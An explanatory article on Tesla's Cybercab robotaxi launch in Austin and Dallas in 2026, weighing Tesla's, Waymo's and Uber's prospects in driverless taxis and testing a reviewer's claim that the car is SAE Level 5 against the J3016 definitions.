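# Tesla's Cybercab: driverless rides and the claim that Waymo's days are numbered

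## The Cybercab, the Austin service and the T3 ride

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla, the American carmaker run by Elon Musk, built it only for automated driving and began carrying members of the public in it in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. People hail it through Robotaxi, Tesla's ride-hailing service and app, which also uses the Model Y, a family car that Tesla sells to the public. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drives both cars. The robotaxis use an unsupervised version of FSD, while the version sold to private owners needs a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over.

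Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the driverless-ride business in the United States, and much of the argument about the Cybercab is about whether Tesla can overtake it. Mike Lowe (2026) sided with Tesla after riding in the car in Austin, in *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered*, a feature for the technology magazine T3. A Reuters report on the launch, carried by GDN Online, called driverless vehicles a central underpinning of Tesla's $1.4 trillion market value, at a time when its ordinary car business faces competition, particularly from Chinese makers.

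### The car

The Cybercab is a low gold coupé, 69 inches wide and 55 high, with a light bar at each end and doors that swing outward and upward. Two people sit side by side in front of a 22-inch touchscreen. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), which the company published the day after the launch event, the car has no glove box or front trunk. The rear trunk can carry 220 pounds (100 kilograms) of luggage, for example two checked suitcases and two carry-on bags, or a small folded wheelchair.

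Tesla relies on cameras alone to see the road. In *A Storm of Cybercabs*, an Associated Press report, Condon (2026) contrasted this with Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxis also use radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Some of the Cybercab's cameras sit on the front fenders and in the pillars behind the doors. Passengers can adjust the heating and cooling but cannot turn it off completely, because the moving air helps keep the cameras' view clear.

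The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies the range of new electric cars in the United States, issued the Cybercab's certificate on 26 May 2026. Motor1's *Tesla Cybercab Finally Reveals Key Specs* reported from the filing that the car has a 48-kilowatt-hour battery, which is small for an electric car, and a 219-horsepower motor that drives the front wheels. The filing also gives a range of 418 miles, but this is a laboratory result, and EVXL's *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP, Front-Wheel Drive* (2026) warned that a buyer would not see that figure on a window sticker. Electrek (2026) put the adjusted range at about 293 miles, in line with Tesla's earlier claim of close to 300. The adjusted range also fits the car's reported consumption of 165 watt-hours per mile, at which 48 kilowatt-hours last for roughly 290 miles.

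The Cybercab charges mainly by wireless induction, in which a pad transfers power to the parked car without a cable. Electrek noted that this generally wastes more energy than charging by cable. Wireless charging suits a driverless taxi because there is no driver to plug it in. The car also has a conventional charging port on the rear bumper, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), a manual for fire and rescue crews.

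### Taking a ride

A rider opens the Robotaxi app, enters a destination inside the service area shown in the app, checks the estimated fare and waiting time, and confirms. At launch, riders could not specifically request a Cybercab. Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* reported that the car a customer got in Austin depended on group size and availability, so a couple might get either model and a family of four would always get a Model Y.

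When the car pulls up, its front light bar glows in a colour the app has assigned to the ride, and the rider checks the license plate. The nearest door opens when the car detects the phone of the person who booked, and closes once that person has buckled up. The trip begins only when every passenger wears a seat belt, the doors and trunk are shut and someone touches Start Ride on the screen. During the ride, passengers can watch the route, adjust the temperature, or use the screen for music and games. They can also change the destination in the app. Tesla does not allow children under 13 in the car.

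Nobody aboard this car can take the wheel, so the ways a passenger can stop it matter more than in most cars. For anything short of immediate danger, Tesla tells riders to touch Pull Over on the screen. The car then looks for a place to stop at the side of the road, which may take a while on a highway. A physical Stop button between the ceiling lights also tells the car to pull over, ends the ride and calls Tesla's support staff. If the car still does not stop, or the danger is immediate, a rider can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at highway speed it might pull over instead. Tesla warns that misusing the lever could injure or kill someone.

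All of these measures rely on the car to stop itself. The lever opens the door even when the car has lost power, but it does not apply the brakes. A passenger's safety in the Cybercab therefore depends on the software in a way that it does not in a Model Y robotaxi, where someone in the cabin could in principle reach the pedals.

Support staff can talk to passengers through the cabin's microphone and speakers, and may look in through a camera by the ceiling lights. The same camera checks how many people are aboard and, after they leave, whether the car is clean and whether they left a bag behind.

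Because the car has no driver, Tesla asks police and fire crews to call its support line to have it immobilized. Tesla then asks them to place obstacles that the car's cameras can see at its front, back and sides, and to chock the wheels. Keeping a door open also stops the car from driving on. As a last resort, crews can cut a marked loop of cable under the hood, which disconnects the high-voltage battery from the rest of the car.

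### From the studio lot to Dallas

Musk had been promising a Tesla ride-hailing network since 2019. Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, at an evening event on the Warner Bros. film lot near Los Angeles, where guests rode around in prototypes. They picked from a short list of destinations on the screen, all of them on the lot.

Eight months later, in June 2025, Tesla began the service in one part of Austin, using Model Ys instead of the Cybercab. Isidore, who covered the start for CNN, described it as far more modest than what Musk had promised. The riders were a select group of the company's fans, and a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of every car as a safety monitor, someone meant to be able to stop the car or take over. Fortune (2025) found it unclear how much influence the monitors had over the cars, or whether staff elsewhere sometimes steered them remotely. The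 fare was a flat $4.20, one of Musk's marijuana jokes. A photograph of Tesla's control room on the first day showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about four and a half miles a ride.

Musk said the next month that the network would reach half the American population by the end of 2025, but it fell far short. Tesla gave its first rides without a safety monitor in January 2026. That date matters for any comparison with Waymo because the useful measure is driverless miles, those covered with neither a driver nor a monitor aboard. Tesla calls them "unsupervised" and Waymo calls them "rider-only". Miles with a monitor in the front seat are weaker evidence because outsiders cannot easily tell what would have happened without that person. Some of Tesla's Model Ys still carried a monitor in September 2026.

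Tesla's service grew little during the spring. On 18 April Tesla announced that it had opened in Dallas and Houston. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reported that the Houston service covered about 24 square miles of the city's northwestern suburbs and had two cars, according to the independent site Robotaxi Tracker. The Dallas service area was about the same size but included all of downtown.

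Meanwhile, Tesla was starting to produce the Cybercab at its factory outside Austin. *Tesla Cybercab*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, reports that Tesla announced the first production car in February 2026, whereas Tesla dates the start of production to April. Both can be true, as carmakers often finish a few cars before the line runs steadily. Musk cautioned in April that output would at first be "very slow".

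Tesla launched its Cybercab service in Austin on Thursday, 3 September 2026, inviting investors, fans and online personalities for the first rides. Executives spoke for about 15 minutes, and Musk did not attend. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, told the guests that the service was "open to the entire public", but EVwire, an electric-car news site, reported that it opened to the general public a day later, at 5 p.m. on 4 September. Most likely, the invited guests rode on Thursday evening and everyone else could try from Friday, though with 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas they might have had to wait. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, immediately said that it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the situation.

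The reports disagree on whether these first riders paid. Smith (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin*, reported that paying customers were riding from the Thursday night, and *The Tesla Cybercab is taking paid rides in Texas*, an article on the motoring site Electrifying, attributed the news of paid rides to Tesla. Reuters reported that Tesla had not specified when it would charge fares, and that executives at the event said they planned dynamic pricing, with fares that rise with demand. The rider guide tells passengers to review an estimated fare before they confirm, which seems to support the reports of paid rides. But Tesla may have carried that instruction over from its *Robotaxi* page, which has the same wording and was written for the service before the Cybercab joined it. The app could evidently handle a fare, but whether Tesla charged one for a Cybercab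 in the first days remains uncertain.

In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari reported the Cybercab's arrival in its second city on 19 November 2026, eleven weeks after Austin. By then Tesla's Robotaxi service had spread to eight cities in Texas and Florida, six of which had only Model Ys: Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. Kothari attributed the concentration in two states to their lighter regulation. Tesla also runs cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those have drivers because the company lacks the California permits for driverless service.

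A few days before the Dallas opening, Tesla also invited selected customers to order the car. Potter reported in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that deliveries would begin in December 2026, with Austin first.

### Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 and, unlike Tesla, does not sell cars to the public. Its taxis are electric cars, including Jaguars, that have the usual steering wheel and pedals but drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Claims Journal's *Watch It, Uber* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Waymo had more than 2,000 vehicles and operated in Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta booked the cars through Uber. Condon reported that by the week of the Cybercab launch Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, while about 200 Teslas were running without a monitor.

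The gap in experience is even wider. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* compared the one million unsupervised miles Tesla was celebrating in September with a Waymo lead of 200 million. Austin is one of the places where the two companies compete directly, so Lowe could have hailed either company's car there.

### The T3 ride

Lowe's article appeared on 10 November 2026 as an opinion feature. Lowe had flown to Austin, trying Musk's Starlink internet service on the plane, and was impressed with the city as "the home of Tesla". Austin was then the only place where the public could ride in a Cybercab, and Lowe correctly expected Dallas to follow within the month. The full headline also claims that the new car marks the end of the Cybertruck, Tesla's angular pickup, and raises questions for Uber. Kothari gives the Cybertruck claim some independent support, reporting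 that Tesla plans to wind down production of the truck in Austin in the summer of 2027 to make room for more Cybercabs.

The article's boldest factual claim is that "Level 5 autonomy is live" in the Cybercab. Level 5, the top of the industry's scale of driving automation, means that a car can drive itself wherever and whenever a competent human could. Lowe infers this solely from the lack of a steering wheel, writing that "it is therefore the first Level 5 autonomous vehicle operating to the public".

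The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel does not make it Level 5. It means that no passenger can take over, so the car has to cope with its own failures. Level 5 differs from Level 4 in how many places the car can drive, and when Lowe wrote, the Cybercab carried the public in one city, to destinations inside an area marked on an app. Tesla itself classes the Cybercab as Level 4 in its June 2026 manual for rescue crews. Level 4 cars need no human driver but work only within set limits.

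The mistake about levels doesn't refute the larger prediction, since a Level 4 car could still beat Waymo, which also runs its taxis in selected cities. But the prediction needs more support than a ride can give. A trip in a driverless car is good evidence of whether the service is comfortable, turns up and goes where it should, but it is almost no evidence of safety. Fifty rides of the length that Tesla recorded on its first day in 2025 would cover about 220 miles, far too few to tell a safe system from a fairly dangerous one.

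Other early passengers also liked the car. Guests at the September launch praised the driving as smoother and more capable than the FSD that Tesla sells to owners, according to Smith, and Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab First Rides* gathered clips that enthusiasts had filmed that night. These were people whom Tesla had invited or who follow the company closely. A guest at the 2024 unveiling similarly told Business Insider that the prototype was "much smoother" than the FSD of that time, but that ride was on a film lot with no ordinary traffic. Tesla could evidently deliver a smooth ride two years before it was ready to put the car on a public street.

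A Reuters reporter had a worse experience as an ordinary customer. In the weeks after Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston, the agency tried the service and found long waits and sometimes no cars at all. The reporter did get three rides in Dallas, but each time the car would not go to the requested downtown address, which was inside Tesla's advertised service area, and stopped about 15 minutes' walk away. Tesla did not respond to questions about this. The rides took place months before the Cybercab reached Dallas, so they don't test the new car, and the service may have improved since. But they do test whether the taxi will take customers where they need to go, which an invited guest at a launch party is unlikely to discover.

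Waymo riders like many of the same things about the service that Cybercab riders do. A writer for Lawfare, who took a Waymo Jaguar to Palo Alto, enjoyed being alone, making phone calls without feeling rude and having no driver to chat with. The writer's complaint was that the car came to a complete halt at every stop sign, which the law requires but human drivers, in the writer's experience, almost never do. Waymo already sells quiet rides with nobody at the wheel, in Austin and elsewhere, so Tesla will have to compete on price, fleet size or reach if it is to drive Waymo out of business.

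## Three views of who will lead in driverless taxis

In October 2026, Musk went further than Lowe, writing that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, traced the remark to a chart that put Tesla slightly ahead of Waymo in driverless miles in Austin. The chart compared Tesla's best week so far with Waymo's average for the spring, and nationwide Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla.

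Waymo's executives think Tesla's method will stop improving before it is safe enough. A third camp, including a prominent Uber investor, expects riders to book several companies' cars through the apps they already have.

### Tesla overtakes Waymo

The case for Tesla is mostly about cost and speed of expansion. Musk has made it piecemeal, on earnings calls and in talks to staff. The writer Tomas Pueyo assembled most of it in a newsletter essay from before the Cybercab entered production, *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber*. It has five premises:

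1. A car designed only as a taxi is cheap to build. The Cybercab leaves out so much that Pueyo expected it to have 60% fewer parts than Tesla's Model 3.
2. Cameras are enough. Eight of them around a car take in more than a pair of human eyes, so what has held machines back is the processing of the images, and that keeps improving. Tesla can therefore save the cost of lidar.
3. Tesla can build cars in very large numbers, whereas Waymo has to buy its cars from other makers.
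4. Tesla's software learns from the millions of cars that customers already drive, so it should cope with a new city without years of local preparation.
5. Owners will eventually lend their own cars to the network, giving Tesla a fleet that it does not have to pay for.

The car's low price is supposed to keep fares low. At the September launch, Tesla's executives promised riders "a first-class experience at coach price", according to GDN Online.

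In March 2025 Musk told staff that the Cybercab line looked more like one for consumer electronics and would ultimately make a car in less than five seconds. Running day and night, such a line would make more than six million cars a year. Tesla's results for the third quarter of 2026 put installed capacity at over 125,000 a year, as Su (2026) reported for Tencent in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. That is about one car every four minutes. Waymo's recall filings in November covered 4,488 vehicles, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, so a full year at Tesla's stated capacity would still produce almost 28 times as many. But capacity is only what a factory could make, and Tesla has not shown that it can put anything like that number of Cybercabs to work.

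The premise about learning depends on how the software works. Tesla uses an end-to-end system, a neural network that takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. Older designs had separate programs to spot pedestrians or read traffic lights. Engineers can improve an end-to-end system's driving as a whole by training it on more examples, and Tesla's customers provide plenty of those. Su reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to the supervised version of FSD.

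In *Cybercab Scale-up*, Paxton (2026) saw some evidence that this approach will let Tesla spread to cities faster than Waymo. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, already works in many countries, and Wayve, a company with a similar strategy, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. These examples suggest that a learned system can handle unfamiliar streets. They are weaker evidence that it can do so with nobody watching, because Autopilot relies on a driver to catch its mistakes.

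The fifth premise has the largest potential effect and the least evidence behind it. Musk compares the plan to Airbnb, with owners adding their cars to the fleet when they don't need them and taking them back when they do. On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, he said that a software update would make millions of customers' cars self-driving (CapEdge, *TSLA*, 2025), but owners are still waiting for that update. Dow (2026) argued in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that private buyers would not be able to use the Cybercab at all.

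Waymo also wants its system in private cars. Dmitri Dolgov, one of its two chief executives, said in an interview covered by The American Bazaar (2026) that the system would eventually be "on your personal car", which would make most sense in sparsely populated areas where a taxi service would be unprofitable. But Waymo would first have to persuade carmakers to build its sensors into new models, while millions of Teslas are already on the road.

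Most of Tesla's advantages depend on whether its software can drive safely with nobody aboard to help. If it can, a cheap car and a large factory could make Tesla's service grow very quickly; otherwise, Tesla will have a lot of cars that it can't safely use. Pueyo accepted this and wrote that Tesla would "floor the accelerator" once its cars had substantially fewer accidents than human drivers, but conceded that they seemed to have many more when no human was supervising. Pueyo quoted the writer Ramez Naam, who described the market as a race between Waymo cutting its hardware costs and Tesla getting its system to drive well enough. That seems about right, although Tesla's progress is harder to measure from outside. Pueyo bet on Tesla, and disclosed buying its stock while writing the essay.

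### Waymo keeps its lead

In August 2026 Waymo published its own account of what it takes to remove the driver, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that the company wanted to counter the idea that better AI offers a quick route to safe driverless cars. Together with what Dolgov and the other chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, have said this year, Waymo's argument comes to this:

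1. A system learns to drive without a human only by driving without a human, and Waymo has been doing that with the public aboard since 2020.
2. Waymo has published evidence that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would over the same distance.
3. Cameras, radar and lidar together can reach a level of safety that cameras alone cannot.
4. The extra sensors are getting cheaper, so Tesla's advantage in cost will shrink.

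Waymo's service began in Chandler, Arizona, and Burch's *Waymo* (2025) called it the first to offer the public driverless taxis without a safety driver. Waymo argues that this matters because people supervising a car step in early or smooth over awkward moments, often without noticing, so the system never has to deal with what would have happened next. This argument challenges Tesla's hopes for its customers' data. Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain but has most of the climb still ahead. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, also stressed the "large volume of fully autonomous data" behind Waymo's system, in a post quoted by CleanTechnica's *The Tesla vs. Waymo Battle Rages on with New Comments* (2025).

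Tesla's supporters reasonably reply that Tesla learns something was going wrong whenever a driver grabs the wheel, and that with more than a million cars on the road, it collects a large number of these mistakes. But these interventions don't show how the car would have got out of trouble by itself. Tesla has been collecting that kind of experience only since January 2026.

Dolgov made the case for Waymo in a talk to young company founders that Electrek covered in *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He described reliability as a "ladder of nines". A system that handles 99% of situations fails once in a hundred, one that handles 99.9% fails once in a thousand, and each extra nine takes roughly ten times as much effort as the one before. Early progress is therefore quick and makes for impressive demonstrations, but anyone who assumes it will continue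 at the same pace will expect a driverless car much too soon. He argued that with cameras alone, the safety curve "flattens out way too early".

Musk agrees that reliability has to improve step by step, which he calls the "march of the nines". The disagreement is about whether a car with only cameras can become reliable enough. Dolgov said that since people drive with their eyes, cameras are a very reasonable choice for a company that only wants to roughly match human performance. Waymo wants to do much better than that. But Dolgov's concession helps Tesla, because riders might accept a taxi that is about as safe as an ordinary driver if it costs them much less, and regulators might allow it. Waymo's argument therefore depends on the public or the law insisting on a higher standard, as well as on what the sensors can do.

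Waymo's evidence for its choice of sensors is also weaker than its executives suggest. Thirumalai said that in the company's tests, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than when engineers removed one or more. That is a good reason to think lidar and radar help, but it doesn't show how safe a car can be without them. Mawakana, in an interview reported by Self Driving Cars 360, said the mix of sensors let Waymo take the driver out in October 2020. That shows what worked with the AI of 2020. AI has improved enormously since then, and Tesla is betting that the improvement makes up for the sensors its cars lack.

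Besides its sensors, Waymo uses detailed maps and a separate safety system that checks each path the driving software proposes and can block it. Thirumalai said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar "at the scale that we operate". So even if cameras prove good enough, Waymo's engineers would still expect trouble from the way Tesla's software makes decisions.

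Waymo's case on cost has become stronger. CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) reports that the company's latest hardware uses radar chips that have become more sensitive and more affordable. Dolgov warned that anyone who bets against lidar because of today's prices is relying on a number with "a fairly short shelf life".

Some outsiders share Waymo's confidence. Leon Poultney, who covered the Cybercab's launch for TechRadar, was not convinced that Tesla would catch up, and Electrek called Tesla's service "basically a demo". Axios was more cautious, noting that Waymo wants regulators and the rest of the industry to adopt safety standards that would favour the company with the longest record, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route.

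Waymo's approach also slows its growth. Mawakana told an audience at Stanford that resisting the pressure to grow quickly takes "a tremendous amount of discipline" (*Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles*, The Stanford Daily). A less cautious rival could overtake Waymo, or it could have an accident serious enough to shut down its service.

### Several companies share the market

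Tesla and Waymo both hope that the company with the better driverless car will end up with the riders. Uber and Lyft already have riders, and can sell them trips in anybody's cars. The investor Bill Ackman, who has put money into Uber, made a case for this view that Pueyo summarised in order to reject it:

1. Driverless cars cope badly with extreme weather, so some places will go on needing human drivers.
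2. Robotaxis are expensive and must be busy nearly all the time to pay for themselves. They will serve the steady part of demand, and people will cover the peaks.
3. Uber also delivers food, which keeps cars earning between passengers.
4. Hundreds of millions of people already have the Uber app and will not download another one for a different kind of ride.

The point about peaks is the strongest of these. Suppose a city needs 500 taxis for most of the day and 1,500 for two hours in the evening. A robotaxi company that wants to serve everyone has to buy 1,000 extra cars that stand idle for the other 22 hours. Uber can cover the evening peak with human drivers, who bring their own cars and go home when it gets quiet. A robotaxi company that gets its passengers through Uber could then own just 500 cars and keep them all busy.

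Waymo has partly accepted this arrangement. Besides its partnership with Uber in Austin and Atlanta, it planned to launch with Lyft in Nashville during 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Burch said in 2025 that Austin customers who ordered an UberX might get a Waymo but could not specifically ask for one. Uber therefore still decided which customers got which cars.

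San Francisco is a difficult case for Ackman's argument. Waymo sells rides there through its own app, and by December 2024 robotaxis had matched Lyft's share of the city's market, according to Burch. Many people were evidently willing to download another app. Pueyo similarly argued that many riders already have several apps and switch when one is too expensive, and added that every driverless car on the street advertises its owner's service.

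Pueyo's answer to the problem of peak demand is less convincing because it assumes that Tesla's plans work. If a Cybercab costs no more than an ordinary car, leaving it parked most of the day is affordable, and if Tesla owners send out their cars at busy times, nobody has to buy extra taxis. But if the Cybercab is expensive to run, or most owners don't want strangers in their cars, the problem remains. Uber's prospects therefore depend partly on the same things as Tesla's.

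Pueyo expects Waymo to work with Uber until enough riders have Waymo's own app, then leave and undercut Uber. Tesla seems unlikely to work with Uber at all. Pueyo says Tesla has turned down Uber's approaches, and Musk said "There's no need" when a CNBC interviewer asked why Tesla didn't buy Uber.

Waymo could have a large lead even in a shared market, if it owned most of the driverless cars in America while Uber and Lyft took many of the bookings. Ackman and Mawakana would then both be right. The bigger threat to Uber and Lyft is a company that can fill its own cars at every hour, because it has no reason to pay them a commission.

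### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the service did not start until June 2025. In July 2025 he promised that it would reach half the American population by the end of the year, and it did not.

Another of Musk's deadlines is weeks away. In May 2025, in remarks Pueyo quotes, he said that by the end of 2026 there would "probably" be hundreds of thousands of Teslas, if not over a million, driving themselves unsupervised in the United States. In the best week Lambert reported, in October 2026, Tesla's whole network covered 558,000 driverless miles. If 100,000 cars had shared that distance, each would have driven less than six miles that week.

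Waymo will probably miss a target too, though by much less. Mawakana forecast in February 2026 that Waymo would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, up from about 400,000. In mid-November the company was still saying "over half a million", and FutureSearch's central estimate for the next official figure was 650,000. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had also barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November, and within a week the company suspended driverless freeway rides across the country. Waymo misjudged how fast a working service would grow, but Musk made the larger error of misjudging when Tesla would have a driverless service at all.

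Musk has set dates too early so many times that his next one deserves very little weight. The missed dates are weaker evidence about Tesla's underlying argument, because a late car can still be cheap, and the Cybercab did eventually arrive. They do count against one part of Tesla's case, the expectation that its software was always about to be ready. In 2020 Tesla had plenty of cars and customers, but it lacked software that could drive the cars safely without help. This sort of delay fits Dolgov's ladder, in which quick early progress is followed by years of work on rare failures.

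But slow progress so far does not prove that Tesla has hit a ceiling, and its critics' judgements can quickly become outdated too. When Electrek called the service a demo in early August 2026, Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor in total. By the middle of October, it was driving more than that in a single week in Austin. This growth shows that Tesla has become much more willing to send out cars without a monitor, but not whether it is right to do so.

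The two companies and their supporters still dispute many of the claims on which the outcome depends. Tesla's hopes of rapid expansion depend on its car being able to drive nearly anywhere, as Lowe's talk of Level 5 implies, and on cameras being enough. Waymo's case depends on its crash record being as good as the company says, and better than Tesla's by a margin that matters. Tesla's five premises also leave out the law. GDN Online reported that federal rules limit how many cars without a steering wheel and pedals a company may sell. If Tesla gets past that limit, it still has to run enough Cybercabs cheaply enough to undercut Waymo. If either company succeeds, riders' choice of app will help determine how much work is left for Uber and its drivers.

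## Whether the Cybercab is a Level 5 vehicle

Lowe's claim that "Level 5 autonomy is live" uses a term from an engineering standard, J3016, so anyone can check it against the definition. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project page *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, Germany's standards institute.

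### The six levels

The levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving, which includes steering, controlling the speed, watching the road and reacting to it, and dealing with failures. The scale also takes account of the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. A domain can restrict places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

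| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Handling a failure | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

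At Levels 1 and 2, the person is still the driver. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1, and Tesla's supervised FSD is Level 2. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any level because it acts only for a moment.

At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, and the person can stop watching the road but has to stay ready to take over. For example, if a Level 3 system for freeway traffic jams reaches a crash it cannot get past, it alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then takes the wheel and steers around it.

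At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave its domain, the system must reach what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. The car might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and summon help, though in some circumstances stopping in its lane is enough. In one SAE example, someone falls asleep in a car with a Level 4 freeway system. Near the end of the freeway, the system alerts the sleeper to resume driving, and if the sleeper doesn't respond, it brings the car to a safe stop. Some Level 3 systems can do this when there is an empty shoulder, but a Level 4 system cannot depend on a person to do it.

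A Level 5 system does the same jobs as a Level 4 system, and the only difference is that its domain has no limits. Within its region of the world, it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. It may pull over and wait for conditions to improve when a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or sheet ice would stop a human driver too.

The manufacturer assigns a car's SAE level according to what it designed the system to do. SAE does not test cars or award levels, and it accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A higher level is also not a sign of better engineering. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

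### What the missing steering wheel shows

Lowe moved from the missing steering wheel to Level 5 in a single "therefore". With the steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.
2. Nobody aboard can drive it or take over when something goes wrong.
3. The system must therefore do all the driving and handle every failure.
4. A car whose system does all that is Level 5.

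The first two steps are true. The third is nearly right, but it overlooks people outside the car. The fourth is wrong because the same description also fits Level 4, and a missing steering wheel doesn't show where a car can drive. SAE warns against this inference, saying that a system is "not Level 5 merely because it operates an ADS-dedicated vehicle", which is its term for a vehicle built to drive itself on every trip.

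A car without a steering wheel or other driver controls can be Level 3, 4 or 5. Earlier editions of the standard restricted such cars to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows them at Level 3 if a remote person is ready to take over by wireless link.

Amazon's Zoox robotaxi also has no steering wheel or pedals, but it is a Level 4 vehicle because it drives only within a limited area. Having no controls is therefore not enough to make a vehicle Level 5, and Lowe gives no other reason to think that the Cybercab is one. Even if it were enough, Lowe would be wrong to call the Cybercab "the first", because the Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, a year before the Cybercab carried its first public passengers.

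Tesla has a plausible claim to a different first. Levin reported in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that the December sales would make Tesla the first company to sell the public a self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, instead of running it as a taxi.

The opposite case is a family car with a steering wheel and software that can drive it on any road in the country, day or night, in any weather a person could drive in. The owner sometimes drives it for pleasure and sometimes sends it empty to the airport to pick up relatives. SAE describes almost exactly this airport trip as an example of Level 5. The steering wheel doesn't affect the level, because the system never needs anyone to use it.

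Leaving out the steering wheel shows that Tesla is willing to rely on its software in the places where it sends the car, a commitment it did not have to make with the Model Y. But a taxi company can limit that commitment to a few familiar neighbourhoods by refusing trips anywhere else.

### Where the Cybercab can drive

Tesla's manual for rescue crews classifies the Cybercab as Level 4. Because manufacturers assign the levels, this nearly settles the car's formal classification. The label could still be too modest. Musk is not known for understating what Tesla's cars can do, but a company might choose a cautious label for legal reasons.

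The service area is small. The Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas at the time of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. Service was due to start in Miami on 10 December, with Las Vegas and Arizona to follow, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

A limited service area does not by itself rule out Level 5. SAE says a car able to drive on every road in the United States could be Level 5 even if it stayed out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. A similar argument for Austin is weaker, because a city is much smaller than a country. Tesla's supporters could say that the company had to start somewhere and that a taxi business needs chargers, cleaners and permits in every city it enters. But SAE says it is wrong to describe a taxi confined to one city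 centre as "fully automated", and it notes that business considerations such as managing risk can themselves be the reason for a limited domain. What the car avoids inside the cities where Tesla already operates is more telling evidence than the size of its service area.

In September 2026 a passenger in Austin took a Cybercab from a supermarket, 99 Ranch Market, to the Domain. The trip takes about ten minutes by highway, but the ride took 70. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, based the story on the passenger's Reddit post, titled "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour". The title was a joke, since passengers can end a ride whenever they like. The fare was $20, roughly the market rate. When the passenger booked, the app showed an estimated price but no estimated time, so the detour came as a surprise.

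Other riders worked out a likely explanation, and the passenger agreed. Tesla's robotaxis did not use Austin's highways, such as MoPac and US-183, and riders said the robotaxis also avoided level crossings, where a road crosses railway tracks at ground level. The Cybercab had to cross the Red Line, a commuter line, so it drove south beside the tracks on ordinary streets to a bridge in East Austin.

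This is one passenger's story, and the part about rail crossings is the riders' guess. A long route isn't necessarily a driving failure, because SAE doesn't count route choice as part of the driving task. A Level 5 car could still choose poor routes. Whether the detour counts against Level 5 depends on why the car took it. If Tesla kept the car off highways and level crossings because the software wasn't ready to use them without help, those are limits on its operating domain, and people with ordinary licences handle both every day.

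Musk's remarks in December support that explanation. A shareholder asked why Tesla's driverless fleet didn't cover a wider area. According to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, he replied that Tesla had to expand carefully and make sure the cars could safely handle any especially dangerous junctions or complicated rail crossings. He did not blame permits or a shortage of chargers. He was describing a system whose abilities still had to be checked place by place, which is how a company extends a Level 4 domain.

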